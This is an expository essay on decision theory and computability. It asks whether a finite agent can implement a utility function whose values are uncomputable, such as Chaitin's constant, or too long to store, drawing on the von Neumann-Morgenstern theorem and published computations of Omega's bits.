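# Which utility functions can a finite agent implement? Uncomputable values and values too fine to store

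## Utility, lotteries and models of a finite agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of choice between options with uncertain results. It represents an agent's values by a utility function, which assigns a real number to each possible outcome. It ranks options by their expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Economists and psychologists use the theory mainly to predict what people will choose, while philosophers more often treat it as a norm for how a rational agent ought to choose. In both uses, an outcome's value can be any real number. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can compute, shows that most real numbers have no algorithm that computes them. Others have finitely many digits, but too many for any physical memory to store.

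Suppose an agent cares about three outcomes: A is the best, with utility 1, C is the worst, with utility 0, and B lies between them. The agent values B at exactly Ω, Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program for a certain universal machine eventually halts. Ω is a definite number, but no algorithm can compute it. A second agent values B at a decimal fraction with 10^130 patternless digits, which no description much shorter than the full list of digits can specify. Both agents satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, but it is much less clear that anything built from finite parts could have either agent's preferences.

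### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery is an option defined by a probability distribution over outcomes. With three outcomes, it is a list of three probabilities that sum to 1. Two lotteries p and q combine into a mixture, αp + (1 − α)q, which gives p with probability α and q otherwise. For example, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a version of the theory written for the proof-checking program Lean 4, mixes (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with α = 0.6 to get (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first entry is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in 1944, took these probabilities to be objective chances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*), so the agent knows the odds and has to supply only the values.

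The notation p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q means that it finds p strictly better, and p ∼ q means that it is indifferent between them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on these comparisons.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
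- Independence: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for every lottery r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, and the same holds with ∼ in place of ≻. An equal chance of the same third thing on both sides leaves the ranking alone.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. No lottery is infinitely better or worse than another.

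Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence condition explicitly, not even in their third edition of 1953. Jacob Marschak and John Nash separately published the first explicit statements in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion in 1952.

The comparisons in the "if" clause of the continuity axiom must be strict. Both Li and Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, print the clause with weak preference, which lets the middle lottery be the same as the better or the worse one. Any expected-utility maximiser with a strict preference then violates the axiom, because a mixture of a better and a worse lottery always falls strictly between the two. Machine-checking a proof does not catch this mistake, because the checker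 verifies only what follows from the axioms as typed.

Completeness matters most for finite agents. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Preferences and Utility*, defends it by arguing that an agent must act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one option to the other. This defence is reasonable for an agent that always acts, but it applies less obviously to a machine that might compute forever over a pair of lotteries without picking one.

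The representation theorem links the axioms to numbers. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where each sum runs over the outcomes x. The function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant: if u represents the preferences, then so does au + b for any a > 0 and any b, and nothing else does.

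One direction of this theorem settles the first part of the puzzle. If the utilities of A, B and C are any real numbers and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences obey every axiom. So an agent that values B at Ω is as rational, by this standard, as one that values B at one half. According to the textbook, rationality sets no conditions on what the utility function looks like. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. On what Lopez-Wild calls the behaviourist reading, the agent only has to choose as if it were maximising u, and u may be just an observer's summary of those choices.

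### What a utility measures

The utility of a middle outcome B describes how the agent chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome, A, with probability t and the worst outcome, C, otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when t is 1 and B when t is 0, and its preference flips somewhere in between. The threshold probability of B is the value of t at which the agent is indifferent. It equals the normalised utility of B, which is B's utility on the scale where C has value 0 and A has value 1.

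Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes a risk-averse agent for whom the outcomes are sums of money. Let C be nothing, B half a million dollars and A a million. This agent needs more than a 73% chance of the million before it will give up a certain half million, so the threshold probability of B is 0.73. The number then fixes other choices. Compare these two lotteries:

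| | a million | half a million | nothing | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.602 |
| M | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.600 |

The agent takes L, although M pays more on average ($600,000 against $510,000). If the threshold had been 0.72, L's expected utility would have been 0.598 and the agent would have taken M. The second decimal place of a utility can therefore affect what the agent would choose, and in principle so can the thousandth decimal place.

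An observer can find those digits by repeated halving. The observer first asks about a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the million. The agent prefers the certain half million, so the threshold lies above 1/2. When the chance is 3/4, the agent prefers the lottery. At 5/8, 11/16 and 23/32 it prefers the certain sum, so after five answers the threshold lies between 0.71875 and 0.75. Ten answers locate it to within a thousandth. Answers for every fraction between 0 and 1 determine the threshold exactly. Two agents with different thresholds, however close, disagree about some lottery, because a fraction always lies between two distinct numbers.

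This method works only for someone who can get an answer at every step. Lopez-Wild points out that the classical proof uses a continuity argument to establish that the threshold exists, but does not show how to compute it.

Uncomputable utilities matter only when they make the threshold uncomputable too. Multiplying all three utilities in the money example by Ω gives 0, 0.73Ω and Ω. Two of these values are uncomputable, but the agent's preferences are the same as before. Every change of scale preserves the ratio (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)), which is the threshold probability. Subtracting and dividing computable numbers gives computable numbers, so if all three utilities were computable on some scale, the threshold would be computable as well. An agent whose threshold for B is Ω therefore has no scale on which all three utilities are computable.

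### Three models of a finite agent

"Finite agent" can mean at least three things, and the two agents of the puzzle fare differently under them.

The least restrictive model is the Turing machine. It has a program, which is a fixed, finite table of instructions, and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. The tape never runs out, and the machine may work for any length of time. To act as an agent, it takes in a description of two lotteries and prints the one it prefers. The description has to be a finite string of symbols, so the natural lotteries to offer it have a finite number of outcomes with fractions for probabilities. Economists also routinely use lotteries with normal distributions, so Lopez-Wild brings in a richer theory to include them. Lopez-Wild recommends computability as a middle ground because it is both realistic and general. Humans, other animals and existing algorithms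 are most likely all computable agents, and the assumption leaves aside how much time and memory a calculation takes.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Cutting a Turing machine's tape to a fixed length gives a similar machine. With 10 control states and a tape of 20 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, it has 10 × 20 × 2^20 possible configurations, or about 210 million. The automaton receives the description of the lotteries as outside input, which may be far longer than anything it can store.

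The third model is a physical system with a limited number of bits. A memory of N bits has 2^N distinguishable states, so the system has finitely many states, like a finite automaton. But a finite automaton can have any fixed number of states, whereas physics limits N for a body of a given size and energy.

No Turing machine can compute Ω, so neither of the smaller models can either. A Turing machine can compute the fraction with 10^130 digits using a program that contains the digits as a list, because this model requires only that the program be finite. That program is about 3.3 × 10^130 bits long, which is a problem only in the third model. Many numbers with endless digits don't need a long program. For example, a very short one can print the decimal digits of one third.

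In computability theory, a computable real number is one that a single program can approximate by a fraction to within any requested error. The square root of one half, 0.7071…, is an example. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, tests whether the square of the midpoint is more or less than one half, keeps the half of the interval that contains the root, and repeats until the interval is no longer than the requested error.

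A type of question is decidable if one program always halts with the right yes or no. Whether a fraction p is greater than the square root of one half is decidable, because a program can square p, double the result and compare it with 1. For p = 0.70 this gives 0.98, so the answer is no, and for p = 0.71 it gives 1.0082, so the answer is yes. An agent whose threshold for B was the square root of one half could use this test to settle any choice between B and a lottery over A and C whose probabilities are fractions.

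A type of question is semi-decidable if one program outputs yes exactly when the answer is yes, but may run for ever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given program halts. Running the program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does. If it is still running, however long it has run, that doesn't prove it will never halt. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this type of question is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer it correctly for every program.

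### Counting programs and utility functions

To judge how unusual uncomputable utility functions are, we can start by counting programs. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. We can list all such strings from shortest to longest, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order, so every program has a numbered place in the list. A collection that can be listed this way is called countable.

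The utility functions cannot all be put in one list. If there are three outcomes, with C at 0 and A at 1, a utility function is determined by the number it assigns to B, which can be any real number between 0 and 1. Given any list of such numbers, written as decimals, we can construct a new number whose nth digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. The new number differs from the nth number on the list in the nth digit, for every n, so it is not on the list. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Applied to a list of all computable numbers between 0 and 1, it produces a number that no program computes.

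There is no contradiction here, because no program can carry out the recipe, even though it resembles a program. The recipe needs a list of the programs that compute a number, and no program can separate those from the ones that at some point run for ever without producing anything further.

Uncomputable values vastly outnumber computable ones. We can cover the first computable number on the list with an interval of length 1/2000, the second with one of length 1/4000, the third with one of length 1/8000, and so on. Together the intervals cover every computable number, and their total length is at most 1/1000. Starting with shorter intervals makes this total as small as we like, so a value for B drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability 1. In this sense almost all utility functions are uncomputable, and each additional outcome adds another value that may be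 uncomputable.

The same counting argument applies to lengths, which surveyors still measure well enough, so it doesn't reveal anything special about choice. Any threshold an agent has for B is within a millionth of some fraction. Replacing the threshold with that fraction shifts the difference between the expected utilities of any two lotteries over A, B and C by at most a millionth. This can change the agent's choice only if the two expected utilities were already that close. But the VNM axioms also apply to choices this close, and no fraction is near enough to Ω to get all of them right.

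## What it means to implement a utility function

A programmer could build the agent with a threshold of 0.73 by storing the utilities 0, 0.73 and 1 and writing a routine that calculates each lottery's expected utility and picks the lottery with the higher one. Another programmer could build an agent that makes exactly the same choices without storing any utilities. Whether both agents implement the same utility function depends on what "implement" means. The word has at least four meanings, and whether a finite agent can implement a utility of Ω depends on which one is used.

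### Four meanings of "implement"

An agent calculates a utility function if it stores the values of the outcomes or can compute them to within any requested error. The first programmer's agent does this, but having the right values doesn't guarantee the right choices. Suppose its routine rounds every expected utility to two decimal places and takes the second lottery in a tie. Offered L and M from the money example, it gets 0.60 for both and takes M, although L's expected utility is 0.602 and M's is only 0.600.

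An agent matches a utility function exactly if it always chooses an option with the highest expected utility under that function, whether or not it calculates the utilities. Every non-obvious choice between two lotteries over A, B and C comes down to comparing the threshold for B with a fraction. For example, L offers 0.40 more chance of B than M does, and M offers 0.29 more chance of A, so an agent should take L only if its threshold is above 0.29/0.40 = 0.725. An agent whose threshold is the square root of one half can apply the squaring-and-doubling test to 0.725. The result is 1.05125, which is above 1, so the agent takes M. The same test settles every other choice over these outcomes without the agent calculating that its threshold is about 0.7071.

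A different agent could make the same choices by computing 0.7071… to as many digits as each choice required. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives both agents the same utility function. MacIver (2021) argues more generally in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory* that the theorem loses information, because nobody can reconstruct the original decision procedure from the utility function it yields.

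An agent matches a utility function to within a given error if it never chooses a lottery whose expected utility is lower than the alternative's by more than that error, where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Suppose A is the best outcome and B has a utility of the square root of one half. An agent that uses 0.707 for B matches the exact function to within a thousandth. If it is offered either B or a 0.7071 chance of A, with the worst outcome otherwise, it takes the lottery, even though B's exact utility is higher by less than a hundred-thousandth.

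With finitely many outcomes, a finite program can use nearby fractions to match any utility function, even one that contains Ω, to within any error above zero. But a smaller error may need a different program. Requiring a single program to take the error as an input and always stay within it is much stronger. Suppose the error is set to 0.001. If the program chooses B over a chance p of A, the threshold is at least p − 0.001. If it chooses the chance of A, the threshold is at most p + 0.001. By repeating the halving search with ever smaller errors, an observer could compute the threshold as closely as desired, so such a program exists only if the threshold is computable.

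Finally, an agent describes a utility function if it can state the function or point to it. An agent might store the sentence "B is worth whatever the true value of Ω is". It can then conclude that A is better than B and B is better than C, because Ω lies strictly between 0 and 1. But it cannot settle every choice between B and a lottery, because if it could, the halving search would compute Ω. An agent can also match a utility function without describing it. For example, the agent that squares and doubles fractions has no words for the square root of one half.

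The two agents that opened the puzzle fail in different ways. Even a small machine can describe Ω in a line and match it to within a millionth, but no machine can calculate it or match it exactly. A Turing machine can describe, calculate and exactly match the fraction with 10^130 patternless digits, but a physical memory is too small even to hold a description of that fraction and can only match it to within an error.

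### Values in the mind and values in the choices

Which of these meanings matters depends on what we take a utility function to be. Lopez-Wild contrasts the behaviourist reading, on which utilities only summarise the agent's choices, with the mentalist reading, on which they are real psychological quantities that guide the agent. Even on the mentalist reading, the agent may be unable to find its utilities by introspection, and an observer may have to infer them from its choices.

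Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took the behaviourist side. They treated expected utility theory as a hypothesis about how people behave, which is valid if it predicts their choices accurately enough. It doesn't matter whether people know the odds, compare expected utilities or believe that they do. The philosopher James Joyce takes a similar view of expected utility maximisation as a norm. He denies that any sensible person would propose it as a decision procedure. He requires only that a third party who knew the agent's preference ranking could represent it as that of an expected utility maximiser.

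Friedman and Savage's version requires only a match to within an error, so it doesn't matter whether an agent values B at Ω or at a nearby fraction. Joyce's version requires an exact match, because his condition covers the whole preference ranking, including choices between lotteries that are almost equally good.

Lopez-Wild's example of a mentalist is the philosopher David Lewis, who treated an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and expected them to guide its actions. Lewis thought it most unlikely that a real person could store and process functions so rich in information, but he thought that someone who did might behave much as we do. In the terms used here, his view is that people probably do not calculate the utility functions that decision theory gives them, but may roughly match them.

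On Lewis's account of the mind, an agent can also have a desire that its choices do not reflect. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains that Lewis identified a mental state by its typical role. A person in the brain state that typically plays the role of a certain desire therefore has that desire, even if the state does something unusual in this person. By this standard, the agent that rounds its totals could still value B at 0.73. Elliott also defends Lewis's claim that a wide range of beliefs and desires would explain an agent's choices equally well. Part of that difficulty disappears when the agent knows the odds, as it does with lotteries, but matching its choices still does not tell us what is happening inside the agent.

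*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes the disagreement as one about whether preferences or utilities come first. On what Easwaran calls the orthodox view, utilities are mathematical constructions out of preferences, so an agent has a utility function only if its preferences fit it. A machine that cannot match Ω exactly therefore cannot value B at Ω. On the "naive" view, utilities come first and determine what the agent ought to prefer, so an agent can have a utility function and still choose badly. The same machine might then value B at Ω, in which case it would make some choices that are wrong by its own values.

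### Representing a choice function and realising it

Alain Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, draws a related distinction for machines. A choice function takes a menu of options and returns the best ones. To represent it computably, in his sense, we need separate programs that generate the options, the menus and the choices, and that list the menus and the sets of chosen options. To realise it, we need one program that correctly pairs each menu with what the agent chooses from it. He argues, in an unsolvability theorem, that a choice function can be computably represented without being realisable.

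A machine realises a choice function when it matches the function exactly. Representing the function is closer to describing it in great detail. Each part has its own program, but there may be no program in the collection that can choose.

In Lewis's closing example, the options are whole numbers, the menus are finite sets of them, and the agent chooses the largest number on the menu. Lewis concludes that no program can realise this choice function. That is wrong if each menu is given as a list, since a program can read through the list while storing the largest number so far. The conclusion does hold if the machine can only test whether a given number is on the menu. If such a machine finds the number 1 and then nothing else up to a million, it still cannot tell whether the menu contains a larger number. Whether a machine can realise this choice function therefore depends on how the menu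 is given.

### What the agent can tell apart

Standard decision theory defines utilities over outcomes, but an agent receives only descriptions as input. It can treat two things differently only if they have different descriptions in its language. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) starts from this limit, and its objects of choice are short programs in the agent's own language.

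The language has a finite set of basic actions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and a finite set of basic tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year". The agent can combine tests using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, so programs can contain other programs. The agent also has a theory, the set of tests it takes to be true of the world.

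The agent has preferences over these programs, and the modeller derives everything else from them. If the preferences are complete, a state of the world can be a full list of which basic tests are true and which are false. Ten basic tests allow at most 1,024 states, and the agent's theory may exclude some of them. Each program then assigns an action to every state. The central axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of programs that, in every state, produce the same actions the same number of times, in any order. If the agent finds each program on the first list, except the last, at least as good as the program in the same position on the second, then it must find the last program on the second list at least as good as the last one on the first. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies this axiom if and only if there are states, outcomes,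 probabilities and utilities for which it maximises expected utility.

Blume and colleagues apply their construction to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group of people read how many patients out of 100 were alive at three points in time after each treatment. Another group read how many had died. The figures were equivalent, but 18% chose radiation in the first group and 44% in the second. In the constructed language, "68 are alive after a year" and "32 have died within a year" are separate tests. An agent whose theory does not link them can rank the treatments differently in the two cases and still maximise expected utility over its own states. The basic version of the construction assumes that agents recognise every logical equivalence between tests, but Blume and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension for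 agents with limited reasoning ability.

An agent's ranking of the options in a small language does not determine exact numerical values. Suppose the language has one test t and two actions a and b, and the agent ranks the options, from best to worst, as a, "if t then a else b", "if t then b else a", and b. Every probability for t above one half fits this ranking, and most of those probabilities are uncomputable.

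Something similar happens to utilities. Imagine an agent that can describe only lotteries whose probabilities are in tenths. With three outcomes, there are 66 such lotteries and 2,145 pairs of them. Each choice depends on how the threshold for B compares with a fraction whose denominator is 10 or less, and no such fraction lies between 5/7 (about 0.714) and 3/4. All thresholds between those two values, including 0.72, 0.73 and every uncomputable one, therefore lead to the same choice in every pair. A finite table of answers matches all of these utility functions exactly. Matching an uncomputable threshold becomes impossible only when the agent has to handle lotteries with ever more finely specified probabilities.

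Blume and colleagues also consider a language that allows random mixtures of programs. If preferences are complete and satisfy suitable versions of cancellation and continuity, expected utility is unique up to scale. In their setup the mixing probability can be any real number, and not every real number has a finite description. But fractions are enough to determine a threshold, as the halving search shows.

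### Do physical agents have only computable preferences?

A short argument seems to rule out agents with uncomputable utilities:

1. An agent is a physical system, and a physical process produces its choices.
2. Physical systems compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute.
3. An agent's preferences are a function that it computes, from descriptions of two lotteries to the one it prefers.
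4. So a Turing machine can compute the agent's preferences.
5. If a Turing machine can compute preferences that obey the VNM axioms, the thresholds behind them are computable.
6. So no agent has an uncomputable utility function.

For three outcomes, the halving search is enough to prove step 5, and Lopez-Wild proves a far more general result. Few decision theorists would object to step 1. Lopez-Wild accepts something like step 4, but only as a realistic assumption about most agents. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) likewise treats reasoners with computable limits as more realistic. Neither work depends on the sweeping claim in step 2.

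Step 2 is the physical Church-Turing thesis, an empirical claim about everything in nature. It goes well beyond the original thesis, proposed by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936, which concerns what a person can work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The physical version has some support from theory. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved a version of it for deterministic machines made of discrete parts, assuming a lower limit on the size of the parts and an upper limit on the speed of signals.

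Critics reply that the laws of physics may allow more than such machines can do. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can go from a computable state to an uncomputable one, but only if the starting wave is not smooth enough. Some solutions to the equations of general relativity would let a traveller receive, within a finite time, the result of a computation that ran for ever. But nobody has built a device that uses either effect, and one would be hard to recognise because any finite list of outputs agrees with some computable function. Step 2 is therefore a reasonable assumption about the agents we know of, but it has not been proved for all possible agents.

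Randomness causes more trouble for the argument, even if no physical system can compute a particular uncomputable function. Suppose an agent has a fair coin and an endless notebook, and builds its threshold for B from coin flips. Each flip halves the threshold's possible range, with heads keeping the upper half and tails the lower. The agent records every result in the notebook and flips again only when a new choice requires it. Offered B or a 60% chance of A, it flips two heads. Its threshold is now between 0.75 and 1, so it takes B. Offered B or an 80% chance of A, it then flips three tails, which puts the threshold between 0.75 and about 0.78, so it takes the lottery.

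With probability 1, the agent settles every choice it meets, never contradicts itself and has an uncomputable threshold. Its only unusual part is the endless notebook. One can object that the agent has no preference between two lotteries until the coin has landed, which would make its preferences incomplete at every moment. No one can use this method to implement a utility function chosen in advance, because the flips have zero probability of producing a given threshold such as Ω. Still, a behaviourist who accepts the endless notebook and looks at the whole run of choices has to say that this agent has an uncomputable utility function.

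Step 3 is the weakest, because the argument needs a function with infinitely many inputs. A physical agent with a limited lifespan can read only finitely many descriptions. A table can contain its answers to all of them, so its preferences are trivially computable. But step 5 then fails, because finitely many answers fit a whole range of thresholds, as they did for the agent that thinks in tenths. To get from computable choices to a computable utility function, we have to ask what the agent would choose if it could read lottery descriptions of any length. The answer depends on which features of the agent we idealise.

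An agent might also get its answers from elsewhere. In 1939 Turing described machines that can consult an "oracle", which correctly answers questions of some fixed type in a single step. A machine with an oracle for whether programs halt could compute Ω and match it exactly. Alain Lewis allows for something like this, noting that further sets of numbers might supply the information a machine needs to realise a choice function. If the source is itself physical, though, step 2 applies to the source and the machine together, so adding an oracle does not avoid the problem. A printed table of Ω's first thousand binary digits would allow a match to within 2^−1000, which is still an approximation. In Lopez-Wild's theorem, the agent's preferences are instead the oracle, and an observer's program is the machine that consults it. An observer who could question an agent whose threshold was Ω would be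 able to compute Ω.

An agent can still describe an uncomputable utility function. Tests in Blume and colleagues' language must be true or false, but the agent need not be able to find out which, so "The thousandth binary digit of Ω is 1" would be an acceptable test. Suppose an agent holds that B is worth Ω, has established that Ω lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and treats all values in that range as equally likely. B's expected value is then 0.75, and the agent chooses as if B were worth 0.75. If further calculation narrows the range, the agent's estimate will change, and so will some of its choices.

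At each moment, this agent's choices fit a computable utility function. On the orthodox view, that function gives the agent's utilities, which change whenever the agent does more mathematics. On the naive view, the agent values B at Ω throughout, and 0.75 is its current estimate of Ω.

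## Chaitin's constant as the value of an outcome

By the definition of Ω, an agent that values B at Ω can establish many of its own preferences by running programs and counting those that halt, but no method can establish all of them.

### A sum over halting programs

The number comes from Gregory Chaitin's *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), which uses machines that read a program one bit at a time and must stop reading exactly at its last bit. On such a machine, no halting program can be the beginning of another. If 01 halts, for example, then 010 and 0111 are not programs. Machines with this property are called prefix-free.

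Suppose we toss a fair coin whenever the machine wants another bit. The tosses spell out a particular program of k bits with probability 2^−k. Because no halting program begins another, we can add these probabilities to get the chance that the machine eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p that halts and |p| is its length in bits. If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 1100, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. For Ω, the machine has to be universal, which means that it can simulate every other prefix-free machine. It then has infinitely many halting programs. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, stresses that there is a whole family of these numbers, one for each universal machine.

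### Approaching Ω from below

An algorithm can compute lower bounds for Ω. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. When a program of k bits halts for the first time, the algorithm adds 2^−k to a running total. The total never falls, and it eventually gets as close to Ω as we like.

Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, carried out a computation of this kind for a machine that uses seven bits for each character. The lengths of its programs are therefore multiples of seven. The shortest programs contribute as follows:

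| Length in bits | Halting programs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.0078125000 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.0078735352 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.0078749657 |
| 28 | 8 | 0.0078749955 |
| 35 | 50 | 0.0078749969 |

The table alone doesn't prove that any digit of the totals is final, even though they seem to settle quickly. Enough long programs could still change an early digit.

In the lecture *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory*, Chaitin called Ω "almost" a computable number in the same sense as π, because a program can keep improving a lower bound on it. But no program for Ω can also work out how large its remaining error could be, which is how we know when a digit of π is final.

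### Why no program can compute Ω

The first n bits of Ω determine whether each program of at most n bits halts. Let r be the fraction these bits represent. (If Ω had two binary expansions, we would use the one that doesn't end in repeating zeros.) Ω is greater than r and at most r + 2^−n. We run all the programs in parallel, adding 2^−k to a total whenever a k-bit program halts, until the total exceeds r. Any program of at most n bits still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω.

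For the machine in the table, the first 14 bits are 00000010000001, which stand for 1/128 + 1/16,384. The total passes this value once the 7-bit program, the 14-bit program and any longer program have halted. Another program of 14 bits or fewer would add at least 1/16,384, which would change the known bits. We can therefore conclude that no other program of that length will halt, without examining any of them.

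If Ω were computable, some program could print as many of its bits as we wanted. We could then use those bits to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. So Ω is uncomputable. It is also irrational, since every rational number is computable.

Many open problems in mathematics are questions about halting. For example, a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly when this program runs for ever. Barmpalias reports a calculation that the first 7,780 bits of one machine's Ω determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true. If an agent's threshold were this Ω, an observer could get those bits by asking it 7,780 questions in a halving search. Extracting the answer from the bits would still be hopeless in practice because,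 as Calude and colleagues point out, the time needed to find the halting programs from n bits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n.

Chaitin also proved that a program of k bits can determine fewer than k + c bits of Ω, where c is a constant that depends on the machine. To see why, suppose that a program of k bits prints the first n bits of Ω. We can extend the program to use those bits to find every halting program of at most n bits, collect their outputs and print the first string that is not among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so the extended program must be longer than n bits. The extension adds a fixed number of bits, c, whatever k and n are, so n is less than k + c.

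A similar limit applies to proofs. Chaitin wrote a universal machine in a version of the programming language Lisp and showed that if the shortest program for a mathematical theory is N bits long, the theory can determine at most N + 15,328 bits of that machine's Ω. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, he concludes that essentially the only way to determine more bits is to add them to the axioms.

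### Choosing between B and a lottery

Suppose the agent with a threshold of Ω can have either B or a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, where q is a fraction.

If q is less than Ω, the running total will pass q after a finite time, and the agent will then know that B is better. If q is greater than Ω, the total will never reach q, but the agent can never tell this from the total alone. The agent may have a separate proof that q is greater than Ω for some values of q, but no method can confirm it for every such q. If a method could, the agent could run it alongside the running total. Since q never equals Ω, one of the two would eventually give an answer, so the agent could settle every comparison. It could then compute Ω by binary search, which is impossible.

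The question "Is B better than this lottery?" is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable. Suppose an agent keeps adding to the total until time runs out, then takes B if the total has passed q and the lottery if it hasn't. It will never take B by mistake, but it will take the lottery by mistake if q lies between its final total and Ω. With a fixed deadline, it behaves exactly like an agent whose threshold is that final total. For example, if it stopped when only the 7-bit and 14-bit programs in the table had halted, its threshold would be 129/16,384.

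### The 64 known bits

To get exact bits of Ω, we need an upper bound as well as a lower one. Calude and colleagues ran every candidate program of up to 84 bits for up to 100 instructions, and proved that those still running would never halt. They found about 3.2 million halting programs. They then counted the ways in which a longer program could begin, and showed that all the longer programs together add less than 2^−68 to the total. Although they had settled halting for programs of up to 84 bits, they could be certain of only 64 bits of Ω, because adding an amount close to 2^−68 could change every bit from the 65th onwards. After the binary point, the 64 bits are:

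0000001000000100000110001000011010001111110010111011101000010000

Adding up the published counts of halting programs reproduces these digits. In decimal, this Ω is about 0.0078749969978. An agent that values B at this number should choose B over a 0.7874% chance of A, but choose a 0.7875% chance of A over B. In the second case, the lottery's expected utility is about three billionths higher than B's.

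With the 64 bits, the agent can rank any two lotteries over A, B and C unless the comparison depends on a fraction inside one particular interval of width 2^−64. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would land there about once in 18 quintillion draws. One fraction in the interval has the 64 known bits followed by a single 1. It falls between the lower and upper bounds that Calude and colleagues obtained, so their calculation doesn't determine whether B is better than that chance of A. They describe the method as essentially impossible to scale up, because no general test can show that a long program will run for ever.

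The choice of machine affects much coarser decisions. In *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers* (2007), Calude and Dinneen found 43 bits of Ω for a more compact machine that reads its data four bits at a time, and 40 bits for a version that reads one bit at a time. Both values of Ω are about 0.062754, and they differ by about a hundred-billionth. An agent that uses either value takes B over a 3% chance of A, but an agent that uses the earlier machine's Ω takes the lottery. Describing B's utility as Ω is therefore incomplete without specifying the machine.

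These results rest partly on human judgement, because Calude and Dinneen screened some of the looping programs by hand. For the first version of the machine, they found that the 43 bits would stay the same even if 5% of the longest programs they had classified as non-halting did halt.

Two machines can also have the same Ω but differ greatly in how much an agent can prove about its bits. Mathematicians can carry out almost all of their proofs in ZFC, the standard system of axioms for set theory. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot prove the value of any bit of Ω, assuming that everything ZFC proves about arithmetic is true. Cristian Calude extended this result by showing that every Ω below one half is also the halting probability of such a machine.

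The Ω with 64 known bits is below one half, so it is also the halting probability of such a machine. An agent that knew B's value only as the halting probability of that machine, and accepted only proofs in ZFC, could never prove that an even chance of A is better than B, even though B is worth less than 1% of A. Another agent could have the same utility function but know B's value as the halting probability of the original machine, and it could prove this easily.

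### Answering each question and answering all of them

For any single value of q, some program gives the right answer. Either a program that always prints "B" or one that always prints "lottery" is correct for that q, even if nobody knows which.

For any finite list of these questions, some program also answers all of them correctly. Suppose we arrange 1,000 different fractions from smallest to largest. The right answer is "B" up to some point in the list and "lottery" from there on, so there are 1,001 possible patterns. We can write a short table for each pattern, and one of these tables gets all 1,000 answers right. Calling Ω uncomputable means only that no single program answers every question about it, and each individual choice between B and a lottery is still computable.

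Suppose an agent has to compare B with every chance of A that is a multiple of 2^−n. The correct answers give the first n bits of Ω, so by Chaitin's result the agent needs a program of at least roughly n bits. About n bits are enough, because the program can store the digits. Each halving of the gap between lotteries therefore requires about one more bit of program. An agent whose threshold is the square root of one half doesn't need a longer program for finer gaps, because the same short test works for every fraction.

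Some uncomputable thresholds take much less storage than Ω. Suppose we number all the programs and let the nth bit of B's utility be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. This utility is uncomputable, but *On the existence of a new family of Diophantine equations for Ω* describes how to find its first n bits from only about log₂ n bits of extra information. To find the first million bits, we need to know only how many of the first million programs halt, a number of about 20 bits. We run them all until that many have halted, and the rest never will. An agent could therefore store a million bits of this threshold as a short program, although computing them might take an enormous time. To store a million bits of Ω, it would need a program of about a million bits.

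### Thresholds easier and harder than Ω

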